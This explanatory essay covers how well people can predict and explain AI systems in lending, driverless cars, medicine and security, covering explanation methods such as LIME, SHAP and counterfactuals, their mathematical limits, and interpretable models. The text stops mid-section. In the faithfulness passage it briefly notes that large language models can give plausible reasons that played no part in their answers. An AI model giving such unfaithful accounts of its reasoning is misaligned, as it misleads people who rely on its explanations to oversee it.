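# Predicting and explaining AI behaviour in medicine, finance, transport and security

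## What it means to predict and to explain an AI system

Hospitals, lenders, carmakers and police forces use artificial intelligence (AI) systems whose errors can deprive people of their lives, money or liberty. Predictability is how well someone can anticipate a system's behaviour, including its errors, before it acts. Explainability is how well someone can give the reasons for its output in a form that a particular person can use. People who can do one of these often cannot do the other.

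Earnest Operations, an American student lender, used computer models to score loan applicants. In July 2025 it agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations about its lending. *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025), from the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, summarises the terms. American law requires lenders to give specific reasons for refusing a loan, and Earnest had software to generate them. According to the settlement, the office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the software sometimes failed to produce a specific reason, and an employee then had to find one "without insight as to why the model declined the application". Earnest denies the allegations, but a lender can face this problem without doing anything wrong. By comparing a model's scores with years of repayments, it can predict fairly well how often the model will err on future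 applicants, provided they resemble past ones, even if nobody at the company knows which fact about a particular applicant pulled the score below the cutoff.

People can sometimes explain an AI system's behaviour without having predicted it. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco, and driverless taxis stopped in the road. Within days, Waymo, which operates the taxis, explained why in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but occasionally request a confirmation check before proceeding. The fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and a spike in requests created a backlog that kept cars waiting. Waymo's own staff had designed the confirmation procedure, and it had worked in smaller outages, but they evidently did not foresee its effect at this scale. Perhaps they should have, since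 Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) argues that failed traffic lights ought to be routine for a self-driving car. It remains unclear whether better testing would have caught the problem.

Philosophers of science once held that explanation and prediction were inseparable. In 1948 Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim argued that to explain an event is to deduce it from general laws and starting conditions, and that the same deduction, made beforehand, is a prediction. Newton's mechanics, for example, can be used both to predict a cannonball's path and to explain it afterwards. Heather Douglas's *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation* recounts how philosophers came to reject this "symmetry thesis", partly because of counterexamples such as the barometer, whose fall is a good sign of rain but does not explain it. According to Shmueli's *To Explain or to Predict?*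 (2011), statisticians have been slower to separate the two, and many disciplines assume that a model with high explanatory power will predict well.

Douglas still links explanation to prediction. She argues that a scientific explanation should generate new, testable predictions, and that one which generates none is suspect. This is a useful standard for explanations of AI. In November 2026 the American road safety regulator opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles, as reported in Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The regulator is investigating whether a software fix from late 2025 stopped the cars from passing stopped school buses. Most of the reported incidents came after the fix, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. If those reports are accurate, the engineers did not understand the fault well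 enough to predict how the repaired cars would behave.

Many AI systems make predictions, as when a credit model predicts default, but predictability here means how well people can predict the behaviour of the system itself. Systems with the same average accuracy can differ in how predictable they are. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) illustrates this with six imaginary self-driving systems, all with an average performance of 62.5%. One gets worse as the road gets more winding, so a passenger with a map can tell which trips to avoid. Another's failures depend on fog. The failures of two others follow no simple pattern, so the passenger cannot tell which trips to avoid.

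### The systems in four fields

In medicine, diagnostic models read a scan or a patient's records and return a finding or a probability. Triage models rank patients or scans by urgency, so an error may cause a dangerous wait without any wrong diagnosis. In finance, credit models estimate the chance that a borrower will default, and fraud models score a card payment just before the bank approves it. In transport, automated driving software detects what is on the road, forecasts what other road users will do and picks a path. Aviation software ranges from flight control to collision avoidance systems that direct pilots to climb or descend. In civil security, baggage screening software marks suspicious shapes in X-ray images, face recognition compares a face with stored photographs and returns likely matches, and intrusion detection flags network traffic that looks like an attack.

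Some AI systems need less explanation than others. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, say a system needs no explanation in two cases: when its errors have no significant consequences, or when people have studied the problem and validated the system in real use so thoroughly that they trust it despite its imperfections. They give aircraft collision avoidance as an example. Driving does not seem to qualify yet. In November 2026 Waymo issued two recalls, over closed freeway lanes and over places where people direct traffic by hand, according to Sinkewicz (2026), in *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*. Waymo points to more than 100 million driverless miles and a record of improving road safety, which may well be right on average, but an average conceals uncommon situations like these.

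Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that explanation, when it is needed, is needed because of "incompleteness", meaning that no one has fully specified what the system should achieve. They distinguish this from ordinary uncertainty, which engineers can measure and reason about. Their medical example is a system designed to control cholesterol without accounting for whether patients will keep to the treatment. More cholesterol data would not reveal this gap, but a clinician who could see the system's objective might notice it.

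### Who needs to know what

A developer wants to know why a model fails in order to repair it. The operator, who may be a radiologist, a loan officer or a baggage screener, has to decide whether to act on a particular output, sometimes within seconds. The person affected by the decision wants grounds to contest it, or to know what to change before applying again. A regulator cares less about any single case than about how the company tested the system and whether it treats some groups worse than others. An accident investigator needs a record of what the system did.

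Engineers have tried to turn such lists into requirements. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez, 2025) describes P7001, a transparency standard from the engineering association IEEE, which has a scale from 0 to 5 for each of five audiences. For an end user, level 1 is general information on how the system works. At level 3 the user can ask why the system did something in a specific case, and at level 4 the user can ask what it would do in a hypothetical case, which amounts to asking for a prediction.

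One explanation will rarely serve everybody. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) points out that regulators and auditors want formality and accountability, which can conflict with the simplicity end users want. A person can also move between these audiences. Winikoff and colleagues cite interviews in which people took the viewpoints of different roles at different times, including roles other than their own.

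### Testing, interpretability and human oversight

Testing means running a system on cases where the right answer is known and counting the errors. It is the most direct way to predict a system's behaviour, and it does not require understanding how the system works inside. However, Doshi-Velez and Kim observe that engineers can almost never test a complex system completely, because they cannot list every scenario in which it may fail. A test also measures only what its designers thought to measure. The Massachusetts Attorney General alleges that Earnest never tested its models for disparate impact, meaning worse results for some racial or other groups. A good overall error rate would not have revealed such a difference.

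Interpretability researchers try to work out how a model gets from its input to its output. They either build models that people can read or devise methods for analysing models that people cannot. They hope to catch a model relying on the wrong evidence before it produces a bad result. A diagnostic model, for instance, might rely on a hospital's label in the corner of the scan. Many of the methods require access to a model's internal numbers, which companies often keep private.

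Human oversight means that a person can check, correct, override or stop a system. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023) distinguishes a human in the loop, who approves every output before it takes effect, from a human on the loop, who watches and steps in when necessary. Both arrangements have drawbacks. Waymo's confirmation checks, meant as a precaution, held up traffic on the night of the blackout. At Earnest, underwriters could in practice override the models until 2018. The Attorney General alleges that Earnest had no written policy for these exceptions and no practice of recording them, and that applicants with similar finances sometimes got different results. If so, the overrides made the lender as a whole harder to predict than its models were.

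### Kinds of explanation

AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination* describes a second refused loan. In July 2015, a Finnish-speaking man in his thirties from a rural area tried to buy building materials online on credit, and the lender Svea Ekonomi turned him down. The company first replied that it didn't have to justify its decision. An official investigation of more than a year found that, because the man had no record of missed payments, the system gave him points according to how common bad credit records were among people of his sex, age, mother tongue and place of residence.

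A global explanation describes how a system behaves in general. In the Finnish loan case, men got fewer points than women, and Finnish speakers fewer than Swedish speakers. A local explanation gives the reasons for one decision, in this case that the applicant was male, Finnish-speaking and rural. A counterfactual explanation describes a difference that would have changed the output. The applicant would have got the loan if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest that global explanations are suited to searching for bias, and local ones to justifying a particular decision. The Finnish tribunal needed both, and it banned the practice in 2018 after the investigation had connected one man's refusal to a general rule.

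A points table like this is an interpretable model, meaning that anyone who has it can see how the inputs produce the score. Most modern image and language systems are opaque models, whose workings people cannot read directly. (Engineers often call them black boxes, but in transport a black box is a recorder that investigators use to find out what happened.) For an opaque model, people usually rely on a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the model has given its output. This may be a feature attribution, which assigns each input a number for its contribution, or a heat map, which highlights regions of an image.

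A post-hoc explanation may be wrong about the model. Winikoff and colleagues consider an explanation that does not reflect the actual reasons potentially worse than none, since it can mislead. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what actually caused the output. One way to check it is to change the supposed reason and see whether the behaviour changes too. The same doubt applies to large language models (LLMs), which can write plausible reasons for their answers whether or not those reasons played any part.

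An interpretable model does not guarantee a true explanation. Earnest's early model for refinancing student loans was a scorecard whose variables and weights people had chosen. One variable was the average default rate at the applicant's college. But staff had to pick the reasons for a refusal from a drop-down menu, versions of which left out some of the educational variables. The Attorney General alleges that when the real reason was missing, staff picked a different one. A more readable model would not have prevented this, because the problem was in the menu.

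### How to judge an explanation

Doshi-Velez and Kim complained in 2017 that researchers judged interpretability by a standard of "you'll know it when you see it", and proposed three levels of evaluation instead.

The most demanding kind of evaluation is application-grounded. Real users do the real task, such as doctors making diagnoses, and researchers measure whether the explanation improves their work, for example by helping them catch more errors. An important baseline is how much an explanation from another human would have helped. Such studies are slow and expensive, but they test whether the system does what people built it to do.

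Human-grounded evaluation uses human participants but simplifies the task so that lay people can stand in for specialists. Researchers may show participants two explanations and ask which is better. In forward simulation, participants see an input and an explanation and must predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. This applies Douglas's demand in an experiment. Forward simulation is also a much better test than asking for a preference, since people can like an explanation without learning anything about the model from it.

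Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. Researchers choose a measurable stand-in for interpretability, such as the number of variables in a model, and try to improve it. This takes few resources, but it is reasonable only if earlier experiments have shown that the stand-in tracks what people can understand. Doshi-Velez and Kim ask that a paper's claim match its test, so a paper that claims to help doctors must involve doctors, or at least people doing something close to a doctor's task.

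In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue that an explanation should also be judged by what people do differently because of it. They call a finding about a model actionable if it leads people to make a decision they would not otherwise have made, in pursuit of a goal outside interpretability research. They grade work on concreteness (how exactly it specifies the action) and validation (how well anyone has tested whether the action helps). A claim that a finding "could inform safety research" scores low on both. In their example, a radiologist gets little from learning which pixels mattered and needs to know whether the diagnosis depends on clinically relevant features. They also insist on comparison with simpler tools. In one benchmark they cite, plain instructions and further training often steered language models better than interpretability methods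 did.

Orgad and colleagues consider an objection they take from the computer scientist David Bau, that nobody can tell in advance which curiosity-driven research will turn out to be useful. They accept this and propose actionability as a standard for the field, without requiring every paper to meet it. They also concede that for many lines of research there is no decisive evidence yet that interpretability works better than the alternatives.

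The proposal seems right as far as it goes, but much depends on what counts as an action. In an older usage, an explanation is actionable if it tells people what to change, such as their income, to get a different result. By that definition the Finnish explanation was not actionable, since the man could hardly change his sex or his mother tongue. Yet it gave a tribunal grounds to stop the practice. The broader definition of Orgad and colleagues covers this kind of action. It also covers a false explanation that persuades people to act badly, so their second scale, validation, has to count the most.

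### What each kind of evidence can establish

Mathematicians can prove that an explanation method must have, or cannot have, a certain property for every model that meets their assumptions, but the proof does not establish whether a given hospital's model meets them. Researchers can use computer tests to alter thousands of inputs and catch unfaithful explanations, but these tests do not show whether a nurse would have noticed. That requires experiments with people. By randomly choosing which participants see an explanation, researchers can isolate its effect on decisions, at least for that task and those participants.

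Trials and monitoring in real use show what happens to patients, borrowers and passengers. They cover the software, the staff and the working routine together, so it is often hard to tell which of them caused a result. Surveys record what people want, believe and say they do, which may differ from what they do. Investigators of a failure can reconstruct a single chain of events in detail and show that such a failure is possible, but they cannot tell how common it is because they start from cases that went wrong. Court rulings and official rules establish what organisations must do, and a ruling also records the facts that the court accepted. A settlement like Earnest's establishes less, because the company denied the allegations and no court tested them.

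## What mathematics shows about explanation methods

A lender whose staff cannot tell why a model refused an applicant can use one of several standard post-hoc explanation methods. All of them require a single case to explain and a model that the lender can run on any input. Because each method is a definite calculation, mathematicians can prove what its result does and does not imply.

### Local linear approximation

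LIME stands for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) based it on the idea that a model too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave almost like a straight line close to one case.

Suppose a model has sorted an email into a category. The software makes several thousand altered copies of the email, each with a random selection of its words deleted, and runs the model on all of them. It gives more weight to the copies closest to the original. Then it fits a linear regression, limited to a handful of words, that predicts the model's output from the words present. The regression coefficients are the explanation. A large positive one means that the word pushed the model towards its answer. For an image the software greys out patches instead of deleting words, and for a loan application it varies the numbers.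 In symbols, LIME looks for

$$\arg\min_{g} \; L(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

Here *f* is the opaque model, *g* is a candidate linear model, and π gives more weight to copies close to the case *x*. *L* is the weighted squared error between *f* and *g*, and Ω is a penalty for using too many words. In 2016, explaining one output of a random forest (a model that combines decision trees, here 1,000) took under three seconds on a laptop, and explaining one from an image network took about ten minutes.

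Someone has to choose how fast the weight falls with distance, and different choices can give different explanations. Because the copies are random, two runs can also give different explanations, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that users should not overlook this uncertainty. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that a list of patches cannot explain a model that labels sepia photographs "retro", because the model responds to the colour of the whole picture. They also concede that no straight line will fit a model that curves sharply even near the case, although the software can measure and report how well the line fits.

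### Shapley values

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a team's winnings among players who contribute unequally. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, adapted it into SHAP, now one of the most widely used explanation methods. In SHAP, the players are the model's inputs, and the winnings are the difference between the model's output for the case being explained and its average output.

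Suppose a credit model has two inputs, income and debt. An applicant's approval probability is 0.50 when neither is known, 0.60 when only income is known, 0.40 when only debt is known, and 0.30 when both are known. Each input's contribution depends on which is added first, so the Shapley value averages that contribution over both orders.

| Order | Change from adding income | Change from adding debt |
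|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | 0.60 − 0.50 = +0.10 | 0.30 − 0.60 = −0.30 |
| Debt, then income | 0.30 − 0.40 = −0.10 | 0.40 − 0.50 = −0.10 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0 | −0.20 |

The two values add up to −0.20, which is exactly the drop from 0.50 to 0.30.

A loan officer who saw the zero and told the applicant that income made no difference would be wrong. Income raised the probability by 0.10 when nothing else was known and lowered it by 0.10 once debt was known, and the two effects cancelled in the average. The model may have learnt, for example, that people who owe a lot despite earning well are bad risks. The model used both inputs when it refused this applicant, so, given the debt, the income counted against them.

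For any number of inputs the formula is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

*F* is the set of all inputs, *S* is a set of inputs already known, and *v(S)* is the expected output given *S*. The bracket is the change in expected output when input *i* is added to *S*. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i*, so with two inputs it is always one half. Twenty inputs have more than a million subsets, so software usually works from a sample of them.

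Lundberg and Lee justify the formula with three axioms. Local accuracy requires the values, added to the average output, to equal the model's output for the case. Missingness requires an absent input to have a value of zero. Consistency requires that an input's value not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before, whichever other inputs are known. Among explanations that assign each input one number and add them up, only Shapley values satisfy all three. LIME in its usual form violates local accuracy, consistency or both, but Lundberg and Lee show that one weighting of the copies makes its regression calculate Shapley values.

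*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the uniqueness proof leaves open the choice of *v*, which defines what the model should do when an input is "unknown".

### Reference data and correlated inputs

Most models cannot run with an input missing, so explanation software fills the gap with values from a reference dataset and averages the outputs. Changing the dataset can reverse the explanation. In a linear model with independent inputs, an input's Shapley value is its weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the reference average. Suppose a model adds 0.01 to its output for every $1,000 of income, and an applicant earns $40,000. Compared with all applicants, who earn $50,000 on average, income gets 0.01 × (40 − 50) = −0.10. Compared with refused applicants, who earn $30,000 on average, it gets +0.10. Both numbers are correct, and a lender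 can publish whichever it prefers. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve Their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) warns that when the law calls for an explanation, its provider and recipient usually have opposing interests, so the provider might manipulate it.

Correlated inputs cause a different problem. Suppose a model uses only debt, and gives an approval probability of 0.80 for low debt and 0.20 for high debt. Half the population has a high income and low debt, and the other half has a low income and high debt. To explain the output for a high earner, the software can estimate the unknown debt from the known income. Since every high earner here has low debt, knowing income alone moves the expected output from 0.50 to 0.80, and income and debt get 0.15 each, even though the model never used income. The software can instead draw the unknown debt at random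 from the whole population. Income then gets 0 and debt gets 0.30, which matches the model. But this method runs the model on high earners with high debt, who do not exist in the data. If the model did use both inputs, whatever it output for these imaginary people would affect the explanation. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP by estimating unknown inputs from known ones, and treat random draws as a simplification.

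### Heat maps

Many heat maps start from the gradient, which is the slope of the model's output with respect to each pixel. A program can compute all the slopes in one backward pass through a neural network and then colour the pixels where the slope is steepest. Raw slopes often look noisy, so a variant called SmoothGrad averages them over many copies of the image, each with random noise added.

A slope only describes tiny changes. Say a credit score rises steadily from 0.2 to 0.7 as income goes from nothing to $50,000, and stays flat above that. For an applicant who earns $100,000 the gradient is zero, although without the income the score would have been far lower. Integrated gradients, a method meant to capture such effects, moves in small steps from a baseline input *x′* to the actual input *x* and adds up the slopes on the way:

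$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x' + \alpha (x - x')\bigr)\,d\alpha$$

With a baseline of zero income, income gets the full 0.5. For images, the usual baseline is an all-black picture. The formula always gives a completely black pixel zero, because it does not differ from the baseline. But in a chest X-ray, the darkness may be the finding, as when air has leaked around a lung.

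### Counterfactual search

A counterfactual explanation is the solution to an optimisation problem. Among all inputs that would have received a different decision, the software looks for the one closest to the actual input:

$$\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{decision}(x') \neq \text{decision}(x)$$

To define the distance *d*, the designer has to decide how many dollars of income count as much as a year of age. A common choice is to measure every input in standard deviations. The designer can also forbid changes to inputs such as age. Complex models have too many candidates to check, so most software returns a close solution that may not be the closest.

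Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, exhaustively searched a German dataset of 1,000 borrowers for counterfactuals, changing one input at a time. The closest counterfactual among all the refused applicants was for someone who had asked for a loan of 1,344 marks and would have been approved for 1,382. The model was a poor one, a decision tree with 68% accuracy on data where approving everybody would be right 70% of the time. The explanation was still accurate, because it correctly described what the model would have done.

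A counterfactual describes one point and guarantees nothing about the points around it, but applicants naturally read more into it. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical 32-year-old whose bank advises her to raise her account balance from $4,000 to $14,000. She plans to save for two years, assuming that a balance above $14,000 would also be enough and that being 34 by then won't matter. The counterfactual guarantees neither.

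### What attributions cannot establish

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022, published in PNAS in 2024), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues asked whether a user can tell from an attribution how a model would respond to a change in one input. Their main theorem covers every method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its values add up to the difference between the model's output and the model's average output over the reference data, which is much the same as local accuracy. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input gets the value it would get on its own. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

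The proof needs two assumptions. The first is that the reference data include some values outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, which is nearly always true. The second is that the model comes from a family flexible enough to behave one way near the case and differently further away, as neural networks of reasonable size do.

Under these assumptions, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any behaviour near the case and any attribution value, some model behaves that way and receives that attribution. The reason is easiest to see in a model whose only input is income, where completeness makes the attribution equal to the model's output for the applicant minus its average output. Two such models can both give an applicant on $40,000 a score of 0.5 and both average 0.5 over the reference data, so income gets an attribution of zero in each. Yet near $40,000, one model's score can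 rise with income while the other's falls, as long as each model's scores at other incomes keep its average at 0.5.

In the worst case, a user who tries to tell rising models from falling ones by their attributions therefore does no better than guessing, because the rates at which the user correctly recognises each kind cannot sum to more than 1. The same limit applies to judging whether an applicant should raise or lower an input to get approved, whether a diagnosis depends on a watermark in the X-ray, and whether the output responds to an input at all. Bilodeau and colleagues point to a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the survival results. The credit example above shows how that inference can fail.

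These are worst-case results, but attribution methods can also fail on simple functions and ordinary trained networks. For a family of simple curves (a random multiple of a power of *x*, minus *x*), Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the sign of the attribution differs from the sign of the slope between a quarter and half of the time. They also trained neural networks on eight standard datasets, and SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tables of data, but not on images.

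Gradients have an advantage here because they are, by definition, right for a small enough change, but nobody can tell from the gradient how small is small enough. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) shows that this difficulty is general. It defines an explanation as informative if learning it leaves a less complex set of models that could have produced it. Gradients and counterfactuals are not informative if one knows only that the model is a smooth function, and SHAP values are not informative if one knows only that it is a decision tree. The explanations become informative if the developer also discloses that the model is simple, for example that the tree is shallow, or attests that the explanation holds throughout a stated region around the case.

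Bilodeau and colleagues suggest a cruder remedy, which is to test the model directly by running it on many altered inputs. Suppose a model's output can never change faster than its inputs, and someone wants to know whether altering a pixel by up to 5% can shift the output by 1%. By their formula, each random trial has a 40% chance of detecting such an effect, so five trials miss it only 8% of the time (0.6⁵) and never give a false positive. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs tested together. For ten pixels, detecting an effect more than 90% of the time takes roughly 20,000 runs. This makes the method practical for checking one X-ray watermark, but not for checking every possible flaw.

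### Explanations with logical guarantees

Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva object to Shapley values on different grounds. They ask which inputs were needed to guarantee the output. An abductive explanation is a set of input values that guarantees the output whatever the other inputs are, with no value that could be dropped. An input is relevant if it belongs to at least one such set. A contrastive explanation, the counterpart of a counterfactual, is an irreducible set of inputs whose values would have to change for the output to change.

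A hypothetical lender approves anyone who has a high income or no debt. For an applicant with a high income and some debt, income alone guarantees approval, so debt is irrelevant in that sense. If all four combinations of income and debt are equally common, the average approval rate is 0.75, and the applicant's Shapley values are +0.375 for income and −0.125 for debt. Debt's value is negative because the expected approval rate falls from 0.75 to 0.50 when debt is considered before income.

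*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant inputs can outrank relevant ones in yes/no functions with arbitrarily many inputs. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) gives worse cases, in which a relevant input gets a value of zero while an irrelevant one does not. These failures affect exact Shapley values, so better sampling would not fix them. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) argues that they occur because every coalition of players makes sense in a game, whereas some sets of inputs should not count in an explanation.

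How damaging this is depends on whether one accepts their definition of relevance. In the lending example, it seems reasonable to say that debt weakened the application without deciding it, and −0.125 fits that description quite well. The false rankings are harder to defend, because a doctor who uses the ranking to decide what to check may look in the wrong place.

Logical guarantees take a lot of computation. To find one abductive explanation, a program can start with every input fixed and release them one at a time. After each release, it checks whether any combination of values for the released inputs could change the output. If so, it fixes the input it just released. Thirty yes/no inputs have about a billion combinations. For a decision tree, the program can follow the branches instead of listing every combination. For neural networks and random forests, no known method avoids exponential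 time in the worst case. The guarantee is therefore easiest to compute for models that people could almost read for themselves. It also covers combinations that never occur in practice, which can make the explanation longer than necessary.

A related method called Anchors takes less computation. It returns a rule, such as "little in the checking account and a loan longer than 31 months", under which nearby cases get the same decision with high probability, but not with certainty.

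### Whether the decision was wrong

Freiesleben, Meding and König argue that counterfactuals, LIME and Anchors cannot provide evidence that a particular loan refusal was a mistake. They count a decision as correct if the lender would reach it by applying its own threshold to the applicant's true probability of repaying, given the facts the lender uses. An explanation may conflict with common sense, for instance by showing that similar applicants get different decisions or that asking for a bigger loan would help. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that even when common sense is right, such a conflict only establishes that the model errs somewhere near the applicant.

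Freiesleben and colleagues give a counterexample with one input between 0 and 1, which equals the true probability of repaying, and an approval threshold of 0.5. When the true probability is below 0.5, the model doubles it. An applicant at 0.20 is therefore estimated at 0.40 and refused, while a similar applicant at 0.26 is estimated at 0.52 and approved. The different decisions show that the model made a mistake, but the mistake was approving the second applicant, since neither should have got the loan. The same may be true of the applicant who asked for 1,344 marks, because the counterfactual does not rule it out. Freiesleben and colleagues discuss Shapley values only in a footnote, where they judge one variant even weaker because it relies on the model's outputs for inputs far from the case being explained.

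They propose three kinds of evidence that would be sufficient. The applicant may find an error in the data and show that correcting it would change the decision. Facts the model did not consider may outweigh the ones it did. Or the lender could train many equally good models and report how many disagree. If 30% would approve the applicant and 70% would refuse, at least 30% of them must be wrong, whichever answer is correct. That 30% is the minimum error rate for a model picked at random, and does not mean that this particular refusal has a 30% chance of being wrong.

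The argument concerns factual mistakes. Freiesleben and colleagues set aside ethical objections, which are a large exception. For example, the Finnish tribunal did not have to know whether the refused man would have repaid his loan, because an explanation that listed sex and mother tongue was enough. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) is also more hopeful, and proposes procedural support that would make counterfactuals more useful for challenging a decision.

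### The case for narrower questions

Defenders of these methods can accept all the theorems and reply that an attribution measures something narrower than its critics demand. In *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026), six models predicted whether a shipment would go by air. For most of them, the quantity ordered got a positive SHAP value and a negative LIME coefficient for the same shipment. These can both be correct, because SHAP compares the quantity with a background population, while LIME estimates the effect of a slightly larger quantity. An order's size can raise the predicted chance of air freight relative to the background, even if a slightly larger order would lower it. The study adds that a practitioner who did not know the difference could easily draw opposite conclusions from the two.

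The defence of these methods is strongest for debugging. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a model to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it classified 94% of held-out messages correctly. LIME showed that the model relied on words such as "Posting", which belonged to the message headers. The developers could then confirm the problem in the training data, where "Posting" appeared in 22% of the messages and 99% of those were in the atheism group. In debugging, an attribution only has to suggest where to look, and a false lead wastes some time. A patient or a borrower usually cannot check an attribution this way. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Christian Bjerring, 2026) defends the methods in medicine too, but experiments are needed to establish whether they help doctors.

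*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) matches each method to an audience: LIME to developers and people who adjudicate decisions, SHAP to auditors and adjudicators, and counterfactuals to the people affected. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but the type of model also matters. In an additive model, which sums separate functions of each input, SHAP values recover those functions exactly, and a doctor can read the effect of age from a plot. In other models the plot can mislead. Günther and colleagues illustrate their proposed explanation cards with a heart disease model. In one plot, the SHAP value for age rises with age among similar patients, yet increasing the age of the patient being explained lowers the predicted risk because the contributions of other inputs change too.

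An explanation card is meant to warn the doctor when this happens. For SHAP, the software takes the 50 most similar patients, varies the age of each, and draws a band around all the resulting changes in predicted risk. The doctor can read the plot in the natural way if the band is narrow, but can learn little from it about the effect of age on predicted risk if the band is wide. The software computes the band without the SHAP values by running the model again with different ages, which is the direct approach that Bilodeau and colleagues recommend.

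## Interpretable models compared with opaque ones

If a lender's staff can read its credit model, they do not need SHAP to find out why it rejected an applicant. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues that organisations should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions in general. She had worked on problems in healthcare, criminal justice, electricity grids and credit, and had not yet found a high-stakes problem that needed an opaque model.

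### Rudin's argument and the replies to it

Rudin argues that if an explanation matched an opaque model on every input, it could replace the model. An explanation simpler than the model must therefore be wrong about some inputs. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it misdescribes one decision in ten, and the people affected cannot tell which.

An explanation can also reproduce a model's outputs and still give the wrong reasons. COMPAS is a proprietary tool that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to be rearrested. ProPublica journalists fitted a linear model to its scores, found that race mattered in that model, and claimed that COMPAS depends on race. Rudin thinks their analysis did not support this claim, because COMPAS may use only inputs such as age and criminal history, which correlate with race.

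The logical argument works best against explanations that imitate the whole model. A counterfactual is a claim about one applicant, and it can be exactly right. Rudin instead objects to counterfactuals because the person deciding often knows something the database lacks. For example, COMPAS does not account for the seriousness of the current charge, and judges are supposed to allow for it themselves. A judge who cannot see inside the model may not know this, and cannot work out how much to adjust. Complicated models also make clerical mistakes more likely. COMPAS needs more than 130 entries per person, so if clerks mistype 1% of them, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰).

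Companies have a reason to prefer opaque models, since they could hardly charge for each prediction if customers could copy the model. Rudin regards this as the one obstacle that only policy can remove. Others object that people will game a model they can read. Rudin replies that gaming is usually a sign of bad design, because whatever raises a credit score ought to make the borrower more creditworthy. Her reply is weaker in security, because a thief who could read a fraud model would learn which payments it fails to flag.

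Rudin suggests that regulators could ban an opaque model wherever an interpretable one performs equally well. A milder rule would require companies to report the accuracy of interpretable alternatives.

### Scoring systems, trees and additive models

A scoring system is a short table of points. One that Rudin describes predicts whether the police will arrest a released prisoner within three years. It has five items, including one point for two or more prior arrests, one for being 18 to 24 at release, and minus one for being 40 or older. A 22-year-old with three prior arrests, none for violating a local ordinance, scores 2, which a second table converts to a risk of 73.1%. A 45-year-old with the same record scores 0, which converts to a risk of 26.9%.

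Doctors have written hundreds of these tables. A common way to derive one from data is to fit a regression and round its coefficients, but *Gradient Boosted Risk Scores* (2026) points out that this loses information. Coefficients of 0.4 and 0.6, for instance, round to 0 and 1. Rudin and her collaborators make a computer search for the best whole-number points directly. The software looks for the model *f* that minimises

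$$\text{average error}(f) + \lambda \times \text{size}(f)$$

where size is the number of items or rules, and λ is the extra error the designer will accept to remove one of them. When the error is the share of people misclassified and λ is 0.01, a rule stays in the model only if it cuts that share by at least one percentage point.

The same formula produces sparse decision trees, which sort people with a few yes-or-no questions. Older software chooses the best question at each step without looking ahead, and can produce a tree with 200 conditions when five would be enough. Finding the best whole tree means searching an enormous number of candidates, so newer programs use theorems to rule out most of them without checking each one. One such program, CORELS, took under a minute to build a model from records from Broward County, Florida. The model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged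 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences.

These rules had error rates similar to COMPAS's. Experts designed COMPAS without machine learning, so the result does not prove that three rules can match the best opaque model. However, Rudin cites other studies in which standard machine learning predicted rearrest no better than interpretable models.

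A generalised additive model has one curve for each input and adds up their heights:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j)$$

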